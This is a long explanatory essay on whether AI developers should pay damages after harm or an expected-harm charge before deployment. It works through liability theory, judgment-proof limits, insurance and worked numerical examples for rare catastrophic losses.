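# Charging AI Developers for Expected Harm or for Actual Damages When Losses Are Rare and Very Large

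## What are the two ways of making an AI developer pay for harm?

A state can use liability for damages or a corrective tax to make a company pay for the harm its activity does to others. A liable company pays after harm has happened, and the amount depends on the size of that harm. Under a corrective tax, the company pays when it carries out the activity, whether or not anything goes wrong, and the state sets the amount according to the harm it expects. Economists developed the theory of both with car accidents, pollution and oil spills in mind. The same choice arises for AI developers, some of whose systems may have a small probability of causing losses larger than the developer is worth.

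An AI developer can be made to pay actual damages, which are due after harm occurs and measured by that harm. It can instead be made to pay an expected-harm charge, which is due when it deploys an AI system and equals the harm society expects from that deployment. Deployment means making the system available for use, whether inside or outside the developer's company, for a stated period or volume of use.

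### Harm to outsiders

The case for either payment starts from the fact that a business can make money while society as a whole loses, because the business's accounts leave out the harm it does to others. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist A. C. Pigou described how one person, while doing a paid service for another, can also harm third parties who have no way to enforce compensation. For example, a factory spoils a residential district, motor cars wear out the roads, and the drink trade makes extra policemen and prisons necessary. Economists now call this external harm, or a negative externality.

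Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm others without charge, and subsidize those that benefit others without payment. Corrective taxes are often called Pigouvian after him. He pointed to the special taxes that nearly all countries put on alcohol, and to the British petrol duty and car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads. His examples are mostly costs that recur steadily. For a harm that may never happen, the tax has to be based on expected harm, which is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

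AI systems can do external harm in the same sense. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) separate the risks that users run themselves, and can avoid by not buying, from the effects on everyone else. For example, if an AI-driven social network distorts an election, the result also affects households that never use the network. In their model, a developer that owes nothing for such effects considers only its own share of them, which is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of households. It therefore releases systems that would do society more harm than good.

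### An invented example

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives an example in his survey of accident law, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). If a release of pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $10,000.

In a larger, invented example, an AI deployment earns its developer $900m a year before safety costs. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm to outsiders, and otherwise it causes none. The developer can take care, which means paying for measures that lower the probability or size of harm. Here care costs $300m a year and halves the chance of disaster to 0.5%.

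| Per year | No deployment | Deployment without care | Deployment with care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before safety costs | 0 | $900m | $900m |
| Cost of care | 0 | 0 | $300m |
| Expected harm | 0 | $1bn | $500m |
| Value to society | 0 | −$100m | +$100m |
| Developer's profit if it never pays for harm | 0 | $900m | $600m |

Of the three outcomes, society does best if the developer deploys with care and worst if it deploys without care. A developer that never pays for harm deploys without care, because care costs $300m and brings the developer nothing.

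In the table, the developer's earnings are the whole benefit of the deployment. This holds in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, where a single seller charges users exactly what the system is worth to them. If users gain more than they pay, the deployment is worth more to society than the table shows, and neither damages nor a charge would make the developer take that extra benefit into account.

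### Payment after harm

Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault. Suppose victims always collect in full. Without care, the developer pays $100bn in one year out of a hundred on average, or $1bn a year, and loses $100m a year overall. With care, it pays $100bn in one year out of two hundred on average, or $500m a year, and gains $100m a year overall. If it considers only its average profit, it deploys with care.

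Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. The social goal is to minimize the sum of care and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Any injurer that pays for its own care and for all of the harm has this sum as its expected cost, so Shavell concludes that it chooses the x that minimizes the sum. At that level of care, spending one more dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar.

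Negligence is a narrower duty, under which the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court treats the $300m programme as reasonable care, the developer has a strong reason to adopt it, because it then keeps $600m and owes nothing even after a disaster, instead of losing $100m on average. So negligence, too, produces the right level of care. But it produces the wrong activity level, which is how much a developer deploys, as distinct from how carefully.

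Suppose the developer considers a second deployment with the same risk, in a market that would bring in only $700m. Care would cost $300m and the expected harm would still be $500m, so the deployment would be a net loss to society of $100m. Under negligence, a developer that takes care doesn't pay for the harm, so it keeps $400m and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it pays for both, expects to lose $100m and doesn't deploy. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which used the example of taxi drivers. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the pedestrians they still injure, so competition lowers fares to a level that doesn't cover those injuries, and people take too many rides.

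Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure only the harm. Under negligence, a court must also determine how much care was worth taking and how much the injurer took, and the standard of care leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe. This could exclude a large share of an AI developer's precautions, which may lie in training methods and internal controls.

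Even so, negligence is the dominant rule in practice. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as the use of explosives. Shavell rejects this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018). A widely used AI service might well be dangerous enough to qualify but too common. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), however, describes a shift in recent reforms and proposals towards stricter liability for high-risk AI systems and, in some contexts, liability without fault. Under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for the harm that remains despite its care, so the fair comparison for an expected-harm charge is strict liability.

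### Payment before harm

An expected-harm charge can leave developers with the same totals as full damages. If the regulator can verify the $300m programme, it charges the careful developer $500m for the year and a careless one $1bn. The careful developer is left with $100m, and the careless one loses $100m. A charge that falls when the developer takes verifiable care is called a care-sensitive charge, while a flat charge depends only on the amount deployed.

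The two instruments match on average, but they look quite different from one year to the next. For the careful developer:

| Developer's result | Ordinary year (99.5% chance) | Disaster year (0.5% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages collected in full | +$600m | −$99.4bn | +$100m |
| Care-sensitive charge | +$100m | +$100m | +$100m |

Over two hundred years the charge brings in $100bn, the cost of the one disaster expected in that time. The state collects the money, and victims receive nothing unless the state passes it on. Damages compensate victims directly, but Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and litigants' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. However, liability costs little in years when nothing happens, whereas a regulator has to assess a charge for every deployment, including the great majority that never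 hurt anyone.

A fine differs from the charge because it punishes the breach of a rule, whereas a developer owes the charge without having done anything wrong. The state may also add a fine to damages, but unlike the charge, that fine comes only after an accident. Shavell recommends such a fine for losses like the death of a child, where compensating the family takes much less money than deterring the injurer.

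A general revenue tax is meant to raise money and is not tied to risk. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list three purposes for taxes on AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for regulators. Only the first determines the size of an expected-harm charge. In the example, a 20% tax on profit, with care deductible, leaves the developer $720m without care and $480m with it, so the developer still earns more by not taking care.

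The charge most closely resembles an insurance premium. Shavell calls a premium actuarially fair when it equals the expected payout, and at that rate full cover for the careful developer's liability would cost $500m a year, the same as the charge. But a premium transfers the duty to pay $100bn to the insurer, and the developer has a reason to buy cover only because it would otherwise owe that sum itself. The charge provides no cover, so if the state collected it and also left the developer strictly liable in full, the careful developer would pay for the same expected harm twice and lose $400m a year on a deployment that is worth having.

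### When the two come to the same thing

The match between damages and the charge comes from simple models, and nobody has observed it in an actual AI market. It is useful because it shows which conditions it depends on: full payment, certainty of being sued, shared beliefs, risk neutrality, observable care and a known probability of harm. If all six held, the choice between the instruments would depend on compensation and administrative cost. For rare and very large harms, the comparison depends on which conditions fail and how badly.

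Whether a regulator can observe a developer's precautions matters mainly for the charge, because the regulator can lower the charge for a precaution only if it can check that the developer took it. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) studies a tax that ignores precautions, either because they are costly to verify or because injurers choose them after the state has set the tax, and finds that injurers then take none. If developers must pay damages in full, they have a reason to take even precautions that no official sees, because those precautions make them less likely to have to pay.

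The two methods also differ in who has to estimate the probability of harm. Under damages, the developer estimates it in advance, and the court measures a loss that has already happened. A regulator setting a charge has to make the estimate itself. Shavell sees this as a real advantage of liability wherever actual harm is easier to measure than expected harm. The regulator's estimate could be far off for an unprecedented AI disaster, especially if harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to account for much of the average.

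Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can test a system on a limited group of users before deciding on full release, and that pays afterwards for whatever harm outsiders suffer. If the developer and society agree about the risks, the developer makes the socially best decisions about testing and release. A charge set at expected harm does equally well in that case, because their formula's corrections for differences of belief drop out. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less in damages than society expects, and it releases too readily.

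A risk-neutral developer judges a gamble only by its average, so it is indifferent between paying $500m for certain and a 0.5% chance of owing $100bn, though few boards of directors would be. Risk neutrality matters only for damages, because the charge doesn't expose the developer to a gamble. In Shavell's survey, the best level of damages for a risk-averse injurer without insurance is somewhat below the harm, because bearing the risk itself makes the injurer worse off. Fairly priced insurance restores the original result if the insurer can observe care and price it. The insurer then has to solve the verification problem that the regulator faces under the charge.

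The assumption of certain suit means that every victim sues and wins. In practice, harm may be hard to trace to the developer that caused it, or spread too thinly to be worth a lawsuit. A developer that expects to escape some liability may stop taking care altogether. If the developer in the example expects to escape liability half the time, its expected damages fall to $500m without care and $250m with it. Care then saves $250m but costs $300m, so the developer drops it and keeps $400m a year. It would do the same at any chance of escape above 40%. The charge avoids this problem because nobody has to prove afterwards who caused the harm.

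Damages equal the harm only if the developer can pay the full amount. Economists call an injurer that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". A careful developer whose deployment brings in $600m after safety costs could pay the $500m charge, but damages would require $100bn at once, more than a century of that deployment's earnings.

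## Why do damages lose force when harm is rare and very large?

Suppose two AI deployments each have expected harm of $1bn a year. One has a 10% chance of causing $10bn of harm, and the other, the careless deployment in the example, has a 1% chance of causing $100bn. If the developer's payable limit, the most it can pay from its assets and insurance together, is $10bn, it pays for the first disaster in full, and its damages average $1bn a year. It also pays $10bn after the second, but that disaster happens a tenth as often, so its damages average $100m a year. Victims or the state bear the remaining $900m a year.

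### The judgment-proof developer

The standard model of this problem comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $30,000 who is liable for $100,000 can lose only $30,000, so they treat the accident as a $30,000 loss when deciding how careful to be.

In the model, the social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, the sum of spending on care and expected harm. If the most the injurer can pay, y, is less than h, a risk-neutral injurer under strict liability minimizes x + p(x)y instead. It spends on care until one more dollar would lower its own expected payment by less than a dollar. If it can pay only a tenth of the harm, it stops while one more dollar of care would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm. Shavell shows that injurers with very few assets take no care, and that above some level of assets, care rises with assets.

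Limited assets also lead injurers to take on risky activities too often. An activity that brings the injurer a benefit b should go ahead only when b exceeds x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But an injurer with assets of only y will go ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100m of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because the utility can lose no more than $100m.

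In the example, a developer with a payable limit of $10bn expects to pay $100m a year in damages without care and $50m with it. Care would save it $50m but cost $300m, so it deploys without care and keeps $800m a year on average, while society loses $100m. Care always saves the developer 0.5% of its payable limit, so the limit must exceed $60bn for care to be worth its cost to the developer. With a limit of $10bn, the developer would also go ahead with any deployment of the same risk that earned more than $100m a year, but society benefits only if the deployment earns more than $800m, enough to cover the care and the remaining harm.

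Negligence preserves the incentive to take care somewhat better than strict liability does. Under strict liability, care halves the developer's chance of paying, whereas under negligence a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Care then saves it the full 1% of the most it can pay, so the $300m programme is worth its cost once that limit exceeds $30bn. Shavell proves more generally that negligence leads injurers to take proper care once their assets reach a level that is still below the harm they might cause and too low for strict liability to give them enough incentive. However, this works only for precautions that a court can observe, and negligence still gives a careful developer no reason to limit how much it deploys.

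A developer could increase the amount it can pay by buying more insurance, but Shavell finds that it has little reason to. Suppose a careful developer has $10bn of its own. Full cover at an actuarially fair price would cost it $500m a year, whereas without cover it expects to pay only $50m. Nine tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. A risk-neutral developer therefore refuses cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets are large enough relative to the harm. This is one reason some people propose compulsory insurance. Even then, a fully insured developer takes the right amount of care only if the insurer can observe that care and lower the premium accordingly. Otherwise, full cover removes the developer's reason to take care.

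Beard (1990) suggested that judgment-proof companies might take enough care, or even too much, rather than too little. A company pays for care partly with money that it would lose anyway in a disaster, so care costs its owners less than the amount spent. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, answer that sensible owners would pay spare money out to themselves as dividends instead of leaving it exposed in the company. Every dollar spent on care would then cost them a full dollar. The dispute hardly matters for rare disasters. With a 0.5% chance of disaster, Beard's effect would make the $300m programme only $1.5m cheaper for the owners.

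### Harms above the limit

In Shavell's model, every accident does the same amount of harm, and taking care changes only the probability of an accident. Van ’t Veld and colleagues let the size of the harm vary. They assume owners will pay damages up to the market value of their company and choose bankruptcy if damages are higher. If A is the harm from an accident and V is the value of the company, society's expected loss from an accident is the average of A, but the owners' is the average of min(A, V), the smaller of the two, so any harm larger than V counts as only V to them.

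A developer saves nothing by reducing a harm that still exceeds the most it can pay. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $100bn of harm. For $20m a year, the developer could install monitoring that lets it shut the system down early, cutting the harm to $50bn. This would prevent $500m of expected harm a year, but a developer that can pay at most $10bn would lose that amount in either case, so it would get nothing for its $20m. The developer would save on damages only if the harm fell below $10bn. If it fell to $5bn, for example, the developer would save an expected $50m a year, while society would save $950m.

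The limit also affects which dangers a developer works on. Suppose two faults would each cost $20m a year to fix. One has a 5% chance of causing $1bn of harm, and the other has a 0.1% chance of causing $100bn. Fixing the rarer fault prevents $100m of expected harm, twice as much as fixing the common one. But for the developer with a $10bn limit, fixing the rarer fault saves only $10m in expected damages, while fixing the common one saves $50m. It therefore fixes only the common one, even if it can afford both. Such a developer could have a good everyday safety record and still neglect the disaster that accounts for most of the expected harm.

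Companies can also reduce how much they can be made to pay. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, and van ’t Veld and colleagues describe how the industry responded. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would curtail oil shipments to the US in ships they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own it in transit, and bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies with one ship each. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the US in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991.

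An AI developer could try something similar by putting its riskiest deployments into a subsidiary with few assets, or by licensing its model to a small company that runs the service. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay for its subsidiary, but the outcome is uncertain. Liability also gives small companies a cost advantage, because they can avoid paying a large claim in full. In the model of van ’t Veld and colleagues, liability puts larger companies at a disadvantage if there are no economies of scale in production or safety. The same model suggests that a monopolist always either takes too little care or charges too high a price, even though its high profits give its owners more to lose.

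### Escape from suit

Even a developer with enough money to pay damages may avoid paying them, because victims never sue or because they lose in court. A developer that can pay the whole $100bn takes care only if the chance that it will have to pay after a disaster is above 60%. If it can pay at most $80bn, that chance must be above 75%, and if it can pay less than $60bn, it doesn't take care even if it is certain to be held liable.

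*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains several ways AI harms could escape the US courts. A victim has to link the developer's conduct to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to the injury. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Other companies may have adapted the model or built it into a service, and each can blame the others. Some harms, such as a manipulated election, don't fit the law of damages well because they injure nobody's body or property. Litigation is also difficult when a harm is spread over many people in many jurisdictions, even if the total harm is large.

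Developers may also avoid paying damages when someone else misuses their system. Suppose a developer releases a system without good safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. US courts tend to excuse the developer if it could not have foreseen the misuse. Public warnings by experts and developers should make that excuse harder to use for AI. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that was clearly foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could differ just as much in how they treat AI developers.

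Even a successful claim can take years, sometimes decades, to reach judgment, and a developer gives less weight to a distant payment. At an interest rate of 7%, $100bn due in eight years is equivalent to about $58bn now. This is below the $60bn at which the $300m programme is worth its cost to the developer, so an eight-year delay could by itself make the developer drop the programme, unless the court added interest to the award. Delay also makes it more likely that the people who decided against the programme will have left the company before it has to pay damages.

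Under negligence, victims must also prove fault, which partly offsets the rule's advantage in the example. A careful developer owes nothing, so spending $300m on care is worthwhile for a solvent developer if careless developers have to pay more than 30% of the time, compared with 60% under strict liability. But victims have to show what precautions the developer should have taken and that it failed to take them, and the company holds most of the evidence. A careless developer is therefore likely to pay less often under negligence than under strict liability.

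Damages can fail because the developer can't pay or because victims don't successfully sue it, and which problem matters more depends on the kind of harm. A single disaster with an obvious cause would attract investigators and lawyers, so victims would probably find the right defendant but learn that it couldn't pay. If millions of people each lost a little to fraud, the developer might be able to pay the total, but few victims would sue. An epidemic started with an AI system's help could cause more harm than the developer could pay for and also be hard to trace to a particular model. Very large losses can also make payment less likely because judges sometimes limit liability that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate".

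### When damages deter too much

Damages can also deter too much if a developer weighs a possible payment more heavily than its expected value. In the example, a careful developer that can pay in full makes $100m a year on average but has a 0.5% chance of losing $99.4bn. A risk-averse board may well decide not to deploy, and society then loses a deployment worth $100m a year on average.

Insurance solves the problem only if it's cheap enough. The deployment earns $600m a year after safety costs, so full cover at the fair price of $500m leaves the developer $100m. If the insurer instead charges three times the expected loss, because it has to hold a lot of capital against one enormous claim and doesn't trust its own estimate of the probability, cover costs $1.5bn a year. The developer can't afford that and may not dare to go without insurance. The multiple of three is an assumption, since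 insurers have little experience to base a price on.

One formula can combine these effects. Let h be the harm, and let L be the smaller of h and the developer's payable limit. Suppose the developer counts each dollar of expected damages as m dollars. It may do so because it is risk-averse, or because it relies on insurance to pay claims and the insurer charges m times the expected loss, charging less when the developer takes more care. A developer that underestimates the chance of disaster behaves as if m were lower. The developer's decision then depends on m × s × L, the size of the disaster as the developer weighs it. Damages are too weak if this amount is less than h and too strong if it is more.

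The example leaves some room for error on both sides. The developer deploys without care if m × s × L is below $60bn, because halving the risk then saves it less than $300m. It abandons the deployment above $120bn, because even with care its expected bill then exceeds the $600m that it earns. In between, it does what is best for society. If suit is certain, the results are:

| Payable limit | Expected damages counted once (m = 1) | Expected damages counted three times (m = 3) |
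|---|---|---|
| $10bn | Deploys without care | Deploys without care |
| $30bn | Deploys without care | Deploys with care |
| $50bn | Deploys without care | Abandons the deployment |
| $100bn | Deploys with care | Abandons the deployment |

The developer with a $30bn limit and a multiple of three makes the right choice by coincidence, because it overweights expected damages that are too low. A developer with a $10bn limit would have to multiply its expected damages by more than twelve before it gave up the deployment. A constant multiple is a simplification, because people usually become more averse to a risk as it threatens more of what they own. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company may be far more cautious than an investor who holds shares in hundreds of companies.

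Damages therefore risk deterring too much mainly when the developer could pay for the harm, victims could prove it, and insurance against it is expensive. Once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, L stops rising while h continues to grow, so damages deter too little, however risk-averse the board is. A wealthy developer can have both problems at once, holding back a useful product for fear of a $20bn lawsuit while doing too little to prevent a $5tn disaster.

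### AI developers in late 2026

AI developers can be liable for damages under US law, but the extent of their liability is uncertain. The default rule is negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably class the development of the most powerful AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would bring strict liability. But judges are reluctant to add to that category, and they usually don't apply it to dangerous objects that a company has already sold. In many states, product liability law is stricter than ordinary negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the few courts to consider the question had not treated software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead.

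Section 230, a 1996 US law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It may protect AI companies less because their systems help produce the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialize in AI told the Journal that the largest developers are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have policies to sell, so their estimates may be high. Much smaller claims have already led to large payments. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) describes a $1.5bn copyright settlement between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and a group of authors, part of which Anthropic was to pay from its own funds.

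The European Union is moving closer to strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but they don't have to prove fault. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should reduce how often developers escape suit for harms the directive covers.

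The directive's scope is fairly narrow. Only individuals can claim, and only for death and personal injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. If an AI-driven cyberattack shut down banks and factories for a week, most of the losses would fall on businesses, which would have to seek compensation under other laws. A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might be quite strong for an unprecedented AI failure, although countries may restrict it. Even when a claim succeeds, the directive doesn't give the developer more money to pay it.

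Insurance adds little to what the largest developers can pay. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted by National Law Review). Anthropic adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a reason to include such warnings, since they help protect the company if investors later sue. A finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says long lists of risks are common in these filings.

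The policies on sale support Anthropic's claim, however. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50m, which is 0.05% of the harm in the example. OpenAI had arranged perhaps $300m of cover for AI risks by October 2025, though Semafor notes that the figure is in dispute. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. If he is right, the developers are at least somewhat risk-averse, since a risk-neutral company would not pay more than the fair price for insurance. They still release new systems without that cover, so its absence evidently hasn't deterred them much.

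The shortage of cover may affect businesses that use AI more than it affects developers. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026, according to a count in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and few have done so yet. AIG, for example, says it adopts the industry's standard forms automatically. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of existing cover for AI losses is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them. A small company that loses this cover might give up a useful AI tool because, unlike the tool's developer, it can't afford one large claim.

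A payable limit of $10bn is now far too low for the richest developers. Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Share sales in November raised more than $107bn and valued the company at about $1.5tn, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But Anthropic has also committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, $69.8bn of it due within a year, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers could claim alongside the victims. Its market value would also fall sharply after a disaster, which the model of van ’t Veld and colleagues doesn't allow for. Even so, Anthropic could probably pay most or all of a $100bn judgment. For a harm of that size, the chance of escaping suit and risk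 aversion would affect its decisions more than inability to pay. A start-up with $1bn could release a system with similar risks but pay only about 1% of such a judgment.

A still larger harm would be more than even Anthropic could pay for. If the disaster in the example cost $5tn instead of $100bn, halving its probability from 1% to 0.5% a year would be worth $25bn a year to society. A developer that could pay $130bn would save only $650m a year. If its owners stood to lose a company worth $1.5tn, they would save $7.5bn a year, and they would refuse any programme that cost more than that.

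## Does a charge equal to expected harm correct the developer's incentives?

A developer that can pay at most $10bn cannot cover a $100bn disaster, but it can afford a charge of $1bn a year. If the charge falls to $500m for a careful developer, the saving exceeds the $300m cost of the safety programme. Under damages, the programme would cost the developer more than it saves. Shavell makes this argument in a footnote to his 2010 comparison of corrective taxes and liability, where he notes that an injurer can often pay a tax on expected harm in full even though it could not pay for the harm itself.

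### A bill the developer can pay

The argument doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let A be the most the developer can pay, h the harm, which varies, and E the average. The developer pays E[min(h, A)] on average under damages and min(E[h], A) under the charge. The developer always pays at least as much under the charge, because the limit applies to the average harm rather than to the harm in each case.

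The charge doesn't depend on lawsuits, and because it is certain, it removes the uncertainty that deters a risk-averse board. A developer couldn't avoid it by moving the deployment into a subsidiary with no assets, as shipping companies did with their tankers, because the subsidiary would owe the same charge and have to pay it before deploying.

For some disasters, only a payment in advance makes sense. An insurance policy that pays out after human extinction would be worthless, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) regards premiums for existential risks as, in effect, a Pigouvian tax. For smaller catastrophes, it suggests that insurers could feasibly cover most or all of about $20bn in damages. This is far more than any AI policy now on sale covers, but only a fifth of the harm in the example.

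The limit on what a developer can pay matters again once expected harm exceeds it. If the disaster would cost $5tn, expected harm is $50bn a year without care and $25bn with it. If the state collects the charge at the end of the year from a developer with $10bn, the developer loses all $10bn either way. Taking care therefore saves it nothing, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

The charge works best when the developer pays the state before deployment, or at least puts up security. A developer that can't pay in advance can't deploy, which is the right result when the deployment is worth less than its expected harm. If it is worth more, investors should in principle be willing to lend the developer the money, but they may not believe its forecasts, and then society loses a useful system.

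### One rate for unequal dangers

So far the regulator has known how dangerous each deployment is. Shavell's 2011 comparison consists of two models in which the regulator doesn't know this. In the first, injurers differ in how dangerous they are.

Let x be an injurer's level of activity, such as the amount of oil it ships or, for an AI developer, the amount it deploys. The benefit is b(x), and each additional unit adds less benefit than the one before. Each unit also causes expected harm y, which differs between injurers. An injurer should increase its activity until the benefit of one more unit equals its expected harm, so that b′(x) = y. This level, x*(y), falls as y rises, so more dangerous injurers should do less.

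The regulator can't observe y and charges everyone the same rate, t, for each unit. An injurer then chooses x*(t), whatever its own y. Shavell derives three results:

- **Proposition 1.** The best single rate is the average expected harm per unit, t* = E(y). Everyone chooses x*(E(y)), which is too little for injurers that are safer than average and too much for those that are more dangerous. Social welfare is b(x*(E(y))) − x*(E(y))E(y).
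- **Proposition 2.** Under liability, if victims sue with probability p and recover in full, an injurer chooses x*(py). More dangerous injurers do less, as they should, but all of them do too much because p is less than 1. Social welfare is the average of b(x*(py)) − x*(py)y over all injurers.
- **Proposition 3.** Liability does better than the tax if and only if p exceeds a threshold p*, which lies between 0 and 1. The tax does better if y varies little enough.

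The threshold exists because welfare under liability rises steadily with the chance of suit. Injurers ignore the harm completely if nobody ever sues, so even a crude tax is an improvement. But liability becomes perfect when every victim sues, while the tax still charges nearly every injurer the wrong amount.

Shavell doesn't calculate p*, but a simple case shows how much it can vary. Suppose the value of each additional unit of deployment falls linearly, and even the most dangerous developer should deploy a little. The threshold is then p* = 1 − √(Var(y)/E(y²)), where Var(y) is the variance of y. Average expected harm is $1bn per unit in each row below, so the flat charge is the same.

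| Expected harm per unit of deployment | Damages do better if the chance of suit exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half of developers $0.9bn, half $1.1bn | 90% |
| Half of developers $0.5bn, half $1.5bn | 55% |
| Nine in ten $0.1bn, one in ten $9.1bn | 6% |

Shavell leaves limited assets out of the model, but they are easy to add. A developer that is certain to be sued but can pay only a tenth of the harm behaves as if p were 10%. Damages are far too weak for such a developer if most deployments are about equally risky. But if one developer in ten accounts for nearly all of the danger, damages still do slightly better than the flat charge. Under the flat charge, the dangerous developer pays $1bn for every $9.1bn of expected harm, or 11%, which is hardly more than it would pay in damages. The safe developers pay ten times the harm they cause, so many useful deployments never happen.

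This calculation assumes that dangerous deployments cause disasters more often, and that the disasters are all the same size. If dangerous deployments cause larger disasters instead, a developer with limited assets pays a smaller share of the harm when the harm is greatest, which strengthens the case for the charge.

The variation among AI deployments is probably closer to the last row of the table than to the first. A chatbot that answers questions about train times has little in common with a system that can write and run cyberattacks. The regulator could reduce the problem by sorting deployments into classes by features it can observe, such as the system's capabilities, the tools it can use and who has access to it. Because y would vary less within each class, a single rate would distort developers' decisions less. But each additional distinction costs money to check, so it is worth making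 only if the improvement in developers' decisions is worth more than that cost.

The rate can also change with the amount deployed. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, show that a well-known argument for sometimes preferring direct limits on quantity to corrective taxes holds only if the state has to use a fixed tax rate even when harm is not proportional to quantity. If a hundred copies of an AI system are more than a hundred times as dangerous as one, the regulator can charge more for each additional copy. But a rising rate doesn't help the regulator distinguish between two developers that deploy the same number of copies with different risks.

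Shavell guesses that taxes suit pollution of air or large bodies of water, because a ton of a pollutant does much the same harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely prove where it came from. He expects liability to do better for most other accidents, including oil spills and falling cranes. In a longer article, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem of Harmful Externalities* (2011), he argues that these differences help explain why governments have used corrective taxes mainly against pollution. AI poses problems for both taxes and liability. The danger varies from one deployment to the next, as with cranes, but the harm may be hard to trace, as with pollution, and may exceed what the developer can pay.

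### Care that the charge ignores

In Shavell's other model, all injurers are equally dangerous and can take precautions. Let e be spending on care per unit of activity and y(e) be expected harm per unit, which falls as e rises. The cost to society of each unit is y(e) + e. The best level of care, e*, minimizes this sum, so y′(e*) = −1.

Under a tax of t per unit of activity, the injurer maximizes b(x) − (t + e)x, where e is spending on care per unit. Any spending on care lowers this amount without reducing the tax, so the injurer takes no care. The best tax is then t* = y(0), the expected harm from a unit of activity without care, and the injurer chooses x*(y(0)) units (Proposition 5). That level of activity is optimal given the lack of care, but society would be better off with more care and more activity.

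Under liability, the injurer minimizes py(e) + e, so it stops adding care at the level e_L where py′(e_L) = −1. If half of all victims sue, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent two dollars of harm. Care under liability is positive but too low (0 < e_L < e*), and the activity level, x*(py(e_L) + e_L), is too high for that level of care (Proposition 6). As in the earlier comparison, liability does better than the tax if and only if the chance of suit exceeds a threshold p* below 1 (Proposition 7).

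In the example, the developer can take only one precaution, the $300m programme. Three possible charges lead it to three different decisions:

| Charge per year | Profit without care | Profit with care | Developer's decision | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $1bn | −$100m | −$400m | Doesn't deploy | 0 |
| Flat, $500m | +$400m | +$100m | Deploys without care | −$100m |
| Care-sensitive, $1bn or $500m | −$100m | +$100m | Deploys with care | +$100m |

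A flat charge of $1bn matches the expected harm from a careless deployment, but it also stops a deployment that would be worthwhile with care. Lowering the charge to $500m, the expected harm from a careful deployment, gives the developer no reason to be careful, because care would cost it $300m without reducing the charge. Any flat charge in between has the same problem. To give the developer a reason to take care, a careful developer's charge has to be more than $300m lower than a careless one's.

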